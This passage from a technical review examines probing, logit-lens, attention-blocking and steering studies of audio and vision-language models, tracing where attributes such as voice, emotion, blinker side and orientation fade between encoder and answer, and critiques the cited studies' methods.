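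Koduru and colleagues also make a claim that goes further than their evidence. Chroma-4B has a 36-layer language model between its audio encoder and its backbone, and they say that style collapses completely at the entrance to that language model. They didn't probe those layers, but inferred the collapse from CKA values of 0.98 to 1.0 between styles. Whisper reached similar values while a probe could still identify its styles, so style may well have got through in Chroma-4B too.

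### Readable attributes behind wrong answers

All three studies find that audio models often fail to use attributes that reach the language model. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment without a probe. Pang and colleagues played the VoxParadox clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch, volume and timbre. Where a task depended on time order, they reversed the answers too. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 38.8%, and it chose the claimed answer 28.9% of the time, down from 68.5%. The encoder and connector must therefore have been delivering some of the relevant information when the clips played forwards.

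Koduru and colleagues asked models to describe a speaker's tone. Qwen2-Audio was right 19.7% of the time, although a probe on its last layer identified the style with 78.7% accuracy. They claim that style information is largely lost before the output, which is true of Qwen2-Audio's answers but not of its hidden states. Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a nearly identical encoder, was right 53.7% of the time. It recognised 93.9% of whispered recordings, compared with 1.2% for Qwen2-Audio.

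They attribute this to Omni's training, which included producing speech as well as text. That is a reasonable guess, but the two models also differ in their connectors and in other parts of their training.

To measure what drives the answers, they used normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Let $N_{words}$ be the NMI between the tone that the model names and the text, and $N_{voice}$ the NMI between that tone and the speaking style. The leakage ratio is then

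$$\frac{N_{words}}{N_{words} + N_{voice}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the tone the model names follows the words, and a ratio near 0 means it follows the voice. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.977, Chroma 0.844 and Omni 0.272.

These values are biased upwards because the dataset has many different sentences but only seven styles. After the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the ratios were 0.787, 0.318 and 0.020. The order of the models is the same, but Chroma is now closer to the voice-driven end, so whether it is content-driven depends on how one counts the sentences.

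In the models that Jo and colleagues built, the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy was largest for music. A probe on the Whisper-Tiny encoder identified the instrument family 90% of the time, while the model using that encoder picked the right letter from a list of options 8% of the time, slightly below chance. Adding the sound to the question raised accuracy by 27 to 74 points on speech and vocal sounds, but by almost nothing on music.

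They then froze the model except for the rows of the output matrix that score the answer letters, about 10,000 to 26,000 numbers per task. Training these rows on labelled examples raised average accuracy across six tasks by 30 to 42 points, depending on the encoder. Accuracy on IEMOCAP, however, hardly changed.

They conclude that the fault lies in the final step from hidden state to letter. However, fitting those rows to labelled examples is much the same as training a linear probe just before the answer. The result shows that the attribute reaches that point in a linear form, but not whether the output matrix is at fault or whether earlier layers should have turned the attribute into the right letter.

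### Encoder, connector and answer in vision models

Tong and colleagues argued in 2024 that weaknesses in the vision encoder hold back the whole vision-language model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) by training linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model, and comparing these probes with the model's text answers. The table shows their results for LLaVA-NEXT 7B, in per cent.

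| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Output probe | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Pascal VOC) | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| Counting from 1 to 4 (PaintSkills) | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

For breeds and species, accuracy drops by 3 to 5 points at the connector and by around 50 or more at the language model. With a 34-billion-parameter language model, the accuracy of text answers on dog breeds rose from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the encoder and connector probes barely moved, so the encoder wasn't the limit on this task. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the joint training of connector and language model causes the loss, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's instruction-tuning examples concerned dog breeds.

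They also say the language decoder loses the information, but this is less certain. Their output probe uses an average over all the output tokens, which could hide breed information that is still readable at some positions.

Probe results on spatial relations agree with Tong and colleagues. Probes on the encoders of CLIP, CoCa, ALBEF and BLIP-2 scored only 47% to 50% at identifying whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, compared with 25% for guessing. But these probes used an average over the whole image, and the same kind of average hid which side the blinker was on in the driving scenes.

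In Chandhok and colleagues' examples, text answers to spatial questions were correct more often than probe predictions at the encoder and connector. The language model receives the image only through the connector, so unless the additional correct answers were lucky guesses, the encoder had captured spatial information that the probes missed.

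## How sound attributes change across the language model's layers

Sound attributes that survive the encoder and connector enter the language model at the audio positions, and its layers must then carry them to the answer position and turn them into a word. Yang and colleagues traced this process with the logit lens in *AudioLens*, and later studies have used probes. The logit lens detects most of the information in the last third of the network, while probes often detect it most clearly near the start.

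### The AudioLens experiment

Yang and colleagues tested three open models: DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct. DeSTA2 also receives a written transcript of any speech. The clips came from SAKURA, a benchmark with 500 clips for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender (2 labels), the language spoken (8), the speaker's emotion (5) and the animal making a sound (9).

The researchers used three forms of prompt. The direct form just starts the model's reply, for example "The speaker's gender is". The second form puts a question before this, and the third also lists the possible answers. All three end with "is", so the next word should be the attribute.

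At each layer $l$, they applied the lens to the hidden state at "is". The layer's information score $I^{(l)}$ is the share of clips for which the lens ranked the correct label above the others. At the last layer, the score equals the model's accuracy when choosing among the labels.

Scores generally rose with depth, but they often dropped sharply at some layer and recovered later. The form of the prompt made little difference. Gender scores were unusual in both Qwen models because they peaked in the middle-to-late layers. In Qwen-Audio, the gender score fell near the end without recovering, so an earlier layer would have given better answers than the model did.

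When DeSTA2 was tested on animal sounds, some layers scored well below the 1/9 expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited training on animal sounds. But if the nine labels are equally common, a layer should still score about 1/9 even when its predictions don't depend on the sound. A much lower score suggests that the predictions do depend on the sound but tend towards the wrong animal, or that the labels are unbalanced.

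### A critical layer for each attribute

To summarise each curve in one number, Yang and colleagues calculated a critical layer $l^*$. It is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds a threshold:

$$s^{(l)} = \max\left(0,\; I^{(l)} - \frac{1+\alpha}{|Y|}\right), \qquad l^* = \frac{\sum_l s^{(l)}\, l}{\sum_l s^{(l)}}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so a layer counts only if its score is more than 20% above chance. With five emotion labels, chance is 0.20 and the threshold is 1.2/5 = 0.24. If four layers score 0.20, 0.34, 0.54 and 0.44, their weights are 0, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, and the critical layer is

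$$l^* = \frac{2(0.10) + 3(0.30) + 4(0.20)}{0.60} \approx 3.17$$

The table gives the critical layer and the accuracy for each model and attribute, averaged over the three prompt forms.

| Attribute | DeSTA2 | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 23.90 / 85.00% | 25.57 / 67.47% | 24.42 / 86.20% |
| Language | 26.23 / 91.53% | 27.95 / 88.73% | 28.56 / 90.47% |
| Animal | 27.53 / 18.67% | 28.95 / 68.20% | 28.18 / 88.80% |
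| Emotion | 28.76 / 33.53% | 30.92 / 43.20% | 29.88 / 64.40% |

Gender has the earliest critical layer in every model, and emotion has the latest. The critical layer usually comes later than the first layer with a good score, although Yang and colleagues describe it as the place where the model resolves the attribute. For example, if a score jumped to its final value at layer 20 and stayed there until layer 32, the critical layer would be 26.

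### Earlier layers and higher accuracy

Attributes with earlier critical layers tended to have higher accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that early resolution leaves more layers to refine and use the attribute. They report these correlations between critical layer and accuracy:

| Model | All four attributes | Without gender |
|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | −0.748 (p = 0.005) | |
| Qwen-Audio | −0.413 (p = 0.18) | −0.924 (p = 0.0004) |
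| Qwen2-Audio | −0.490 (p = 0.11) | −0.879 (p = 0.002) |

These figures don't describe individual clips. The p-values match a calculation with 12 data points per model, one for each combination of attribute and prompt form, or 9 without gender. Even 12 points overstate the evidence, because the three prompt forms gave similar curves and so aren't independent tests. Averaging DeSTA2's results over the prompts leaves four points, with a correlation of about −0.77, but the p-value rises to 0.23.

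Excluding gender from a test of the idea is also hard to justify. Yang and colleagues exclude it because it has its own pattern across layers, but it is also the attribute that fits the idea worst. In Qwen-Audio, gender has the earliest critical layer, yet its 67.47% accuracy is only 35% of the way from guessing to perfect performance, compared with 87% for language and 64% for animals.

The threshold can produce some of the correlation by itself. Suppose the scores for two attributes with five labels both start at 0.20 and rise in a straight line through 32 layers, one to 0.80 and the other to 0.35. The weaker one crosses the 0.24 threshold later, so its critical layer is 24.5, compared with 22.4 for the stronger one. That two-layer difference is larger than the one between emotion and animals in Qwen2-Audio.

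The correlation between early resolution and correct answers may reflect a real effect, but it could also arise because some attributes are easier, so the model both resolves them early and answers correctly. To show that early resolution itself helps, researchers would have to use the same clips and change the layer at which the attribute becomes available.

### What happens when the answer is wrong

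In the best-known AudioLens result, which used the prompts that list the options, scores generally rose with depth for clips the model got right, but peaked at some layer and then fell sharply for clips it got wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that some layers encode the attribute well and later layers degrade it.

Part of this pattern is guaranteed by how the clips were sorted. A clip counts as correct if the last layer chose the right answer, so the last layer must score 1 on the correct clips and 0 on the wrong ones. Nearby layers usually make similar choices, which pulls their scores toward the same values.

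Suppose every layer picks the right label for 60% of clips, but widely separated layers make their mistakes on different clips. Overall accuracy stays at 60%, so information isn't being lost on average. But if the clips are sorted by whether the last layer labels them correctly, accuracy climbs from 60% to 100% across the layers for one group and drops from 60% to 0% for the other.

The fall at the end is therefore not evidence of anything, but the earlier peak can be, because it means a layer favoured the correct label on clips the model eventually got wrong. To count as evidence, the peak has to be higher than a layer could reach without information from the sound. Yang and colleagues don't make that comparison for those clips.

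The usual chance level can be too low a baseline for scoring earlier layers on clips that the last layer gets wrong. With five labels, a random choice scores 0.20, but a random choice among the four labels that the last layer rejected scores 0.25. Gender is the extreme case because it has only two labels, so any layer that disagrees with a wrong last layer is right. If the last layer always predicted "male", a layer that always predicted "female" would score 1.00 on these clips, although neither prediction depends on the voice.

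A fairer test would hold the final answer constant. A researcher could take only the clips that the model labels "male" and check whether layer 20 favours "female" more often for women's voices than for men's. If it does, layer 20 has information about gender that the final answer doesn't reflect.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the peaks are more than noise. When Yang and colleagues added DeSTA2's hidden state from the peak layer to a later layer, the model's accuracy on animals improved. Adding states from randomly chosen layers helped less.

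### Blocking the sound at the last token

Yang and colleagues also compared the score at "is" with the score at the token before it, which names the attribute, such as "gender". The score was usually lower at "gender", especially in the last few layers, even though text models often collect facts about something at the words that name it. The comparison is slightly biased against "gender", because the late layers at that position help predict "is" rather than an answer.

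They then used attention blocking to stop the last token, "is", from attending to the sound. Every other token's attention was unchanged, so information about the sound could reach "is" only through the words of the prompt. For DeSTA2, they also blocked the last token's attention to the transcript. In most cases, both the scores and the final accuracy dropped noticeably.

The models therefore rely heavily on a direct route from the sound to the last token. This is probably the best-supported finding in AudioLens because it comes from changing the model's computation, although Yang and colleagues don't report a control that blocks other positions. They suggest this reliance may explain why these models do badly on questions that require an attribute as an intermediate step. If the model retrieves the attribute only when it is about to output it, earlier reasoning steps can't use it.

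### Voice and meaning in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got very different results with probes in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*. They probed all 28 language-model layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio for the speaker's age group, gender and emotion, averaging the hidden states over the audio positions and using 100 recordings per label. In both models, probe accuracy was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and kept falling until it was close to chance.

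Information about meaning also changed at layer 7. The accuracy of probes trained to recognise spoken commands was low up to layer 6, jumped at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. The hidden states at layers 7 to 14 also separated commands that share most of their words but have opposite intents, such as switching a light on or off, much more clearly than those at earlier layers.

In another test, one synthetic voice stated an age of six, seven, twenty-nine or thirty and then made a request. The hidden states for the child and adult ages began to diverge at layer 7 and were least alike around layer 14. When a child's voice and an adult's voice made the same request without stating an age, their hidden states became more alike over these layers, so the audible age was fading as the stated age began to shape the representation.

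Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that training focused on content suppresses information about the voice. The similarity results alone can't show this, because a probe can sometimes tell very similar hidden states apart. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on their probes, and other probes of the same model gave conflicting results. Koduru and colleagues could identify speaking style from Qwen2.5-Omni with about 81% accuracy at the connector and 74% at the last language-model layer, compared with 14% for guessing.

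Both groups averaged over the audio positions, so averaging can't explain the difference. Style may persist into deeper layers than age, gender or emotion. Koduru and colleagues also used recordings of human speakers, while Yang, Wang and colleagues used synthetic voices. Koduru and colleagues standardised the hidden states before training their probes, and Yang, Wang and colleagues describe no such step. Without standardisation, a few dimensions with very large values in the deeper layers could make it hard for a probe to learn from a few hundred recordings.

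Training experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the team's probes missed something. The team trained different ranges of layers to adapt replies to the speaker, for example by telling a child to ask an adult for help. A reply scored 1 if it suited the speaker, 0 if it was general and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. A model that treated everyone as a child would average 0 on age, because half the recordings had adult voices.

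Training only layers 20 to 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni raised its average score from 0.010 to 0.575 on age and from 0.100 to 0.590 on gender. The layers below were frozen, so the output of layer 19 must still have contained information about age and gender. The same training didn't help with emotion, and in Kimi-Audio it didn't help with any of the three attributes. Those failures could mean that the information was lost in earlier layers, but training could also fail for other reasons.

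Results for emotion in other models conflict. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) found that, in three models, probes got worse at reading emotion from the voice and better at reading sentiment from the words as depth increased, both with averaged states and with the last hidden state. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) instead found that emotion in the voice became easier to read with depth in a model that can listen and speak at the same time. Its probes' accuracy at separating angry from happy speech rose from 56.7% at layer 0 to 69.2% at layer 8 and 75.0% at layer 24.

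### From pitch to gender in Gemma 4 12B

Gemma 4 12B has no audio encoder, so probing its language model can show the whole process from raw sound onwards. Rahul and colleagues probed the language model's input and all 48 layers on 4,620 recordings of people reading English sentences, from the TIMIT collection. They tested the probes on speakers not used in training, except when the task was to identify the speaker. The baseline in the table is the result of always predicting the most common class or the average value, or of guessing in the case of speaker identity.

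| Property | Measure | Baseline | Peak score | Peak layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | $R^2$ | 0.00 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Loudness | $R^2$ | 0.00 | 0.94 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Speaker identity | Accuracy | 0.2% | 99.7% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Voiced or unvoiced sound | Macro-F1 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 7 | 0.62 |
| Gender | Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.998 | 8 | 0.998 |
| Speech sound (57 types) | Macro-F1 | 0.003 | 0.65 | 11 | 0.08 |

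Probes for simple acoustic properties peak first, followed by those for properties of the speaker and then speech sounds. The order is only approximate because several peaks are broad. Probes for the start of a word peak at layer 11. They could distinguish a new word from a change of sound within a word, so they detected more than an acoustic change.

After their peaks, accuracy on speaker identity falls to 1.6% by layer 24, and the score for speech sounds falls to 0.13. But gender is as easy to read at the end as at layer 8. The deeper layers seem to keep a broad distinction between voices while losing the finer ones that separate hundreds of individuals.

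The deep-layer results need some caution. Rahul and colleagues report that the score for gender stays at or above 95% of its peak from layer 1 to layer 33, yet equals the peak at layer 48. If both figures are right, the score dips below 95% after layer 33 and recovers by layer 48. With shuffled labels, the deep-layer scores for pitch and loudness are erratic, which also suggests that some of the late declines may come from difficulty in training the probes.

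Rahul and colleagues gave Gemma sound without a question, so the input didn't require it to keep any particular attribute for an answer. Their curves show how Gemma processes speech by default, but they can't show why it would answer a question about a voice incorrectly.

### Changes that people hear and models miss

Ryu and Yanaka (2026) combined probes with questions that are very easy for people in *VocalGrad*. They gradually or abruptly changed one property of a speech recording, such as volume, pitch, speed or background noise, and asked the model whether it increased or decreased. The test has 21,600 clips covering nine properties.

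Six people averaged 94.4% accuracy on a sample of the clips. All five models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, Kimi-Audio, reached 51.8%. Some nearly always gave the same answer. Audio Flamingo 3 answered "increase" for 0.7% of clips, while Step-Audio 2 mini did so for 87.0%.

Rewording the questions didn't help. Across nine alternative questions about volume, pitch and speed, Kimi-Audio's accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 53.2%, even though its share of "increase" answers varied from 0% to 40.1%. Giving models four solved examples didn't help much either. When Ryu and Yanaka replaced speech with pure tones, so that words couldn't distract the models, the best score on any property was 64.2%.

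They then probed the four open models, using training clips from speakers who weren't in the test. They split each clip into 16 stretches, averaged the hidden states at the audio positions within each stretch, and joined the averages in order.

For volume, background noise and roughness (a crackling effect), probes at the audio positions were still nearly perfect at the last layer. But in more than half of the nine categories, they did worse at the last layer than before the language model. At the answer position, information about the change had built up by about layer 5, then stayed readable or faded towards the output, depending on the property.

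Ryu and Yanaka see two kinds of failure. Information about volume, noise and roughness reaches the last layer but doesn't determine the answer, which is a use failure. Information about properties such as pitch and speed becomes harder to read as it passes through the layers. Judged at the last layer, those failures are closer to encoding failures, even though a probe can read the attribute at layer 5.

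Training divided the attributes in the same way. Training a small update to Kimi-Audio's output matrix alone raised accuracy to between 88% and 99% on volume, noise and roughness, but only to 57.0% on pitch and 53.3% on vibration. Updating the other linear layers as well raised accuracy to 98.7% on pitch and 99.2% on vibration. As with Jo and colleagues' retrained output rows, the gains from training the output matrix alone confirm that the information reaches the matrix but don't show that the matrix caused the failure.

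It is also unclear whether the probes detected change at all. Ryu and Yanaka probed Kimi-Audio at single positions, placing the question before the sound. The table shows the percentage accuracy at the end of each quarter of the clip and at the answer position.

| Position | Layer 1 | Layer 10 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first quarter | 85.5 | 82.8 | 75.1 |
| End of second quarter | 78.3 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
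| End of third quarter | 78.5 | 69.5 | 64.7 |
| End of fourth quarter | 92.4 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Answer position | 93.1 | 88.8 | 85.5 |

Inside the language model, the position at the end of a clip's first quarter can't attend to anything later in the clip. Yet a probe there correctly predicted which way the property would change 85.5% of the time, probably because clips start differently depending on the direction of change. For example, a clip with increasing noise starts clean, and one with decreasing noise starts noisy. The two kinds of clip sound more alike towards the middle, which would explain the lower scores there.

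Kimi-Audio's audio encoder may also have mixed later sound into earlier positions, and Ryu and Yanaka do not settle what caused the pattern. But if the starting level explains most of the pattern, the probe could succeed without comparing two moments. The model might then represent "noisy at the start" without computing "decreasing". That would still be a use failure, but the model would have failed to make a comparison somewhere in its layers as well as to choose the right word.

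### Where probes and the lens agree

Both methods suggest that the words of the question are a poor place to look for the attribute in late layers. When Ryu and Yanaka put the sound before the question, a probe on the word naming the property scored 91.6% at layer 1 of Kimi-Audio, slightly above the 90.6% at the answer position. By layer 25 it had fallen to 71.1%, against 76.8% at the answer position. This fits *AudioLens*, where lens scores were lower at "gender" than at "is". The probe's 71.1% is still well above chance, so the word carries some information about the sound. The drop in accuracy after blocking shows only that this information wasn't enough for the model to answer as accurately as before.

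The methods also give consistent evidence that some attributes fade before the output. VocalGrad's evidence is better than that of the AudioLens curves for wrong answers, because Ryu and Yanaka didn't sort their clips by the model's answer. The closest AudioLens match is the unsorted gender curve in Qwen-Audio, which fell near the end.

The results differ on when the information becomes available. In Qwen2-Audio, the critical layers for the four attributes lie between 24 and 30. But Koduru and colleagues' probes read speaking style from the audio positions of the same model with 78% to 80% accuracy at every layer of the language model. The attributes and positions differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, they suggest that a rising lens score mostly reflects the model converting information it already has into words.

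*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar account for emotion. Middle layers may use emotion information in several directions, while later layers concentrate the part that affects the answer into directions that match output words. The paper's interventions fit this account. Replacing a small set of directions that a probe could read but that lay outside the model's own readout had limited effect on the answer, while replacing the part aligned with the readout, or the whole hidden state, had a strong effect.

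The same difference in timing appears at the audio positions. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) used the logit lens and found meaningful words for sounds mainly in the last five layers. Words for sources, such as "drill" or "horse", appeared more consistently than words for actions, such as "drilling". Fan and colleagues consider lens readings from early layers inherently noisy and limit their own claims to the middle layers. A low lens score in the first half of the network is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is missing there.

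## How visual attributes change across the whole model

The driving study by Theodoridis and colleagues uses the same kind of probe to track four attributes in images from the first encoder layer to the last language-model layer. An object's presence becomes readable in the encoder. Attributes that depend on arrangement may become readable only in the middle of the language model, and the direction an object faces never becomes fully readable there.

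### Eight sets of simulated scenes

Theodoridis and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to render two sets of counterfactual images for each attribute, because matched photographs of real traffic are hard to collect in large numbers.

| Attribute | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is a pedestrian ahead? | Is a traffic barrel ahead? |
| Count (zero to four) | Pedestrians | Traffic barrels |
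| Spatial relation | Which of a truck's blinkers is on | Which side of the road a pedestrian is on |
| Orientation | Which way a pedestrian is walking | Which way a bicycle is moving |

The objects appear at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres. The set for the pedestrian's side of the road starts at 10 metres because at 5 metres the pedestrian falls outside the camera's view. Each distance has its own probes.

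The six models tested all have fewer than 4 billion parameters, because the computers in vehicles can't run larger ones. Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B are general models. VST-3B had extra training in spatial understanding and counts as two models, one from before a stage of reinforcement learning (VST-SFT) and one from after it (VST-RL). DriveFusionQA had extra training on driving scenes.

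### Presence and count

In the first encoder layers, probes for whether an object is present do no better than guessing. By the middle-to-late encoder layers, they are almost perfect for objects up to 20 metres away. They do worse from 30 metres on, and barrels are harder to detect than pedestrians. At the same distance, a barrel covers about a third as many pixels as a pedestrian. The models have probably also seen many more pedestrians in training.

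Probe accuracy for distant objects improves inside the language model. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, Ovis2.5's chance-corrected accuracy (0% for guessing, 100% for perfect) increases by 32% between the first and last language-model layers. The encoder's output must have held more information than the probe could find. The probe probably missed it because averaging diluted the few patches that a distant pedestrian affects, whereas attention can pick those patches out.

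Counting accuracy follows a similar course, climbing in the encoder and staying level through the early language-model layers, but then rising more sharply. For pedestrians 10 metres away, chance-corrected accuracy in Ovis2.5 goes from 67.6% at layer 12 to about 87.8% at layer 16, which means the probe counts correctly in about 90% of images instead of 74%. Accuracy then stays level through the last layer. Barrels are slightly easier to count than pedestrians, because they stand in a neat row and never overlap.

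In Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, the count becomes a little harder to read at the connector, but the language model then makes it easier to read than it was before the connector. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports a similar recovery in three models that use CLIP encoders. When the researchers interfered with attention so that the visual features carried less context, the language model could largely recover the lost performance.

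### Blinkers and sides of the road

Averaging over the whole image hides the blinker almost completely in the encoder. In the middle of the language model, chance-corrected accuracy at short distances rises from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers (from about 55% to 95% of images classified correctly). All six models show this jump, though it is slightly smaller in DriveFusionQA.

Probes on the two halves of the image could already identify the blinker in some encoders, so the jump probably marks where the language model turns a layout into an explicit "left" or "right". The probes that show the jump read the average image token together with the answer position, so they can't show which of the two changed. At 20 metres or more there is no jump, and even the probes on the two halves find little information about the blinker in the encoder.

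A pedestrian's side of the road is easier to decode. Probes on the two halves are nearly perfect in the encoder at short distances, and the jump in the middle of the language model also occurs at longer distances. A pedestrian is much larger than a blinker and more common in training images, so the difference may have little to do with the spatial relation itself.

### Which way a bicycle points

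Orientation doesn't follow this pattern. Probes on the two halves of the image can decode a bicycle's direction from the encoder when the bicycle is nearby, especially in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but not when it is 20 metres or more away. For a pedestrian five metres away, the same kind of probe has some success in the middle encoder layers, but its accuracy falls in later layers.

In Ovis2.5 at five metres, the language model makes the blinker easier for a probe to identify, but not the bicycle's direction. A probe on the whole-image average at the last encoder layer identifies the blinker 57.7% of the time, while a probe on the answer position at the last language-model layer identifies it every time. For the bicycle's direction, the two figures are 86.2% and 84.0%.

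Theodoridis and colleagues attribute orientation failures at short distances mainly to the language model. This explanation fits the bicycle better than the pedestrian, because information about the pedestrian's direction already seems to weaken inside the encoder. They suspect that the models have not learned to connect orientation with its visual appearance. Judging orientation may also be harder than identifying which blinker is lit. The lit blinker's location gives the answer directly, but a bicycle can stand in the same place facing either way, so the model has to work out which end is the front.

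VST and DriveFusionQA show broadly the same pattern across layers as the general models for all four attributes. Extra training on spatial or driving questions evidently did little to change where an attribute becomes readable.

### The probe against the model's own answer

The table gives the model's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of a probe on the answer position at the last layer, both in percent. Objects are 5 metres away, or 10 metres for the side of the road.

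| Image set | Ovis2.5 | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | DriveFusionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 99.0 / 99.5 | 87.0 / 94.8 | 94.0 / 95.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Barrel present | 91.0 / 100.0 | 82.0 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Pedestrian count | 86.5 / 88.9 | 75.8 / 84.6 | 78.3 / 88.2 | 83.4 / 82.2 |
| Barrel count | 86.8 / 98.4 | 74.2 / 96.1 | 88.0 / 97.6 | 82.3 / 96.9 |
| Blinker | 100.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 50.0 / 89.2 |
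| Side of the road | 98.0 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 97.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 63.0 / 99.0 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 50.0 / 64.9 | 53.0 / 63.0 | 45.0 / 60.5 | 50.0 / 66.6 |
| Bicycle's direction | 49.0 / 84.0 | 50.0 / 79.0 | 40.0 / 75.0 | 50.0 / 79.4 |

In Theodoridis and colleagues' terms, the failure on the pedestrian's direction is perceptual because both numbers are low, while InternVL3.5's failure on the blinker is cognitive because only the model's number is low.

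The bicycle shows both kinds of failure. In Ovis2.5, the probe still gets 16% of the images wrong, so the information about the attribute has not fully arrived. The model's answers are no better than guessing, so it also fails to use the information that did arrive.

The same comparison shows that training on driving data didn't eliminate use failures. DriveFusionQA identifies the pedestrian's side of the road correctly in 63.0% of images, while the probe reaches 99.0%. All three general models score at least 98.0% on that question.

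Whether a use failure appears can also depend on the prompt. The standard prompt listed the possible answers and asked for a single word. When the researchers instead asked the question alone and compared only the probabilities of the possible answers, Ovis2.5's accuracy on the blinker fell from 100.0% to 50.0%, and Qwen3-VL's from 100.0% to 52.0%.

Restricting the choice to the possible answers can't alone have caused this, because a correct word that ranks first in the whole vocabulary also ranks first among those answers, so the change of prompt must be responsible. Without the request for a single word, a model would probably start its reply with something like "The", so the answer position doesn't yet have to favour "left" or "right".

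### How much the probe owes to its training

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained for each two-way question on 800 labelled images much like the test images, while the model was given only the question. The probe can learn from the labels which viewpoint "left" refers to and the best threshold between the two answers.

A misplaced threshold alone could produce a large gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. Suppose the model's score for "left" exceeds its score for "right" by 2.1 when the left blinker is on and by 1.4 when the right one is on. The model always answers "left" and gets 50%, while a probe that learns a threshold of 1.75 gets 100%. This would be a use failure, since the blinker doesn't determine the answer, but a mild one that a single correction could fix. Using labelled images to adjust only the threshold would show how much of the gap it accounts for.

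Unfamiliarity with the task probably doesn't explain InternVL3.5's trouble with the blinker. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL answer the same question perfectly, so the wording is clear enough. When asked which side of the road the pedestrian is on, InternVL3.5 chooses between "left" and "right" with 98.0% accuracy, so it can turn a location into those two words.

The probe's training could fully explain the smaller gaps. Qwen3-VL counts pedestrians correctly in 78.3% of images and the probe in 88.2%, a difference that might arise because the probe learned slightly better boundaries between neighbouring numbers. DriveFusionQA scores 1.2 points higher than its probe on this task, well within the uncertainty of the test.

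Training can also improve a model's answers without making the attribute much easier for a probe to read. VST-SFT names the correct blinker in 58.0% of images and VST-RL, after reinforcement learning, in 81.0%, while the probe's accuracy rises only from 98.1% to 99.7%. Some use failures may therefore come from a lack of practice in putting a particular attribute into words. If so, the model fails because it lacks the kind of training on that attribute that gives the probe its advantage.

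### Checks on what the probes learned

Theodoridis and colleagues ran three checks on whether the probes had learned the attributes. The first compared probe weights. Paired probes generally had similar weights, but the two orientation probes had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20. InternVL3.5 was a less expected exception, since its two presence probes and its two spatial probes also differed a lot even though they were accurate. The researchers suspect that this model represents which object is present more than whether any object is present.

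For the second check, they steered the models with the probes' weights while the models described an image. In one example, subtracting the "person" direction from Ovis2.5's image tokens removed a pedestrian from the description but left the barn and the cornfields. Each test used 50 images. Excluding DriveFusionQA, steering changed the description as intended in 94% to 100% of valid cases for presence, 77% to 100% for the blinker, and 43% to 71% for the number of barrels. Steering orientation didn't have the expected effect.

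These rates are generous because the researchers tried five strengths per image and counted a success if any worked. They also left out images where the original description didn't mention the correct state. They report no comparison with random directions of the same length, so the rates don't show how often an arbitrary direction would have worked.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a model normally uses the direction. Steering switched the blinker in 26 of 31 valid descriptions from InternVL3.5 and 15 of 17 from DriveFusionQA, yet both models answer the direct question about the blinker at chance level. The descriptions and the direct question used different prompts, but steering along this direction seems able to change a word that the blinker itself doesn't determine.

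The opposite happened with counting in DriveFusionQA, where steering changed the number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 valid descriptions. The researchers suggest that training on driving scenes may have weakened the count's influence on the output, though they say their experiment can't establish this. Their explanation is doubtful because the model counts pedestrians correctly in 83.4% of images when asked, which means the count must influence those answers. The researchers may instead have steered at the wrong layer or strength.

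In the third check, on real street photographs, Qwen3-VL's counting probe scored lowest and VST-SFT's scored highest, at 90.4%. The presence scores are high, but the paper describes all the photographs as showing pedestrians. If so, those scores measure how often a probe detects a pedestrian who is there, but not how often it wrongly reports one on an empty road.

None of the checks covers spatial relations or orientation in real photographs, though the study's most interesting findings are about those attributes. CARLA's textures and objects are more uniform than real ones, so a blinker may be easier or harder to read on a real truck. The study also doesn't test larger models or non-linear probes.

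### Tasks that encoders solve and models fail

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the training problem by reading encoders without a trained probe. They tested DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's category labels, each on its own and as part of a multimodal model with the Vicuna v1.5 language model. Training the multimodal models didn't change the encoders, so any difference in accuracy between an encoder and its multimodal model has to arise after the encoder.

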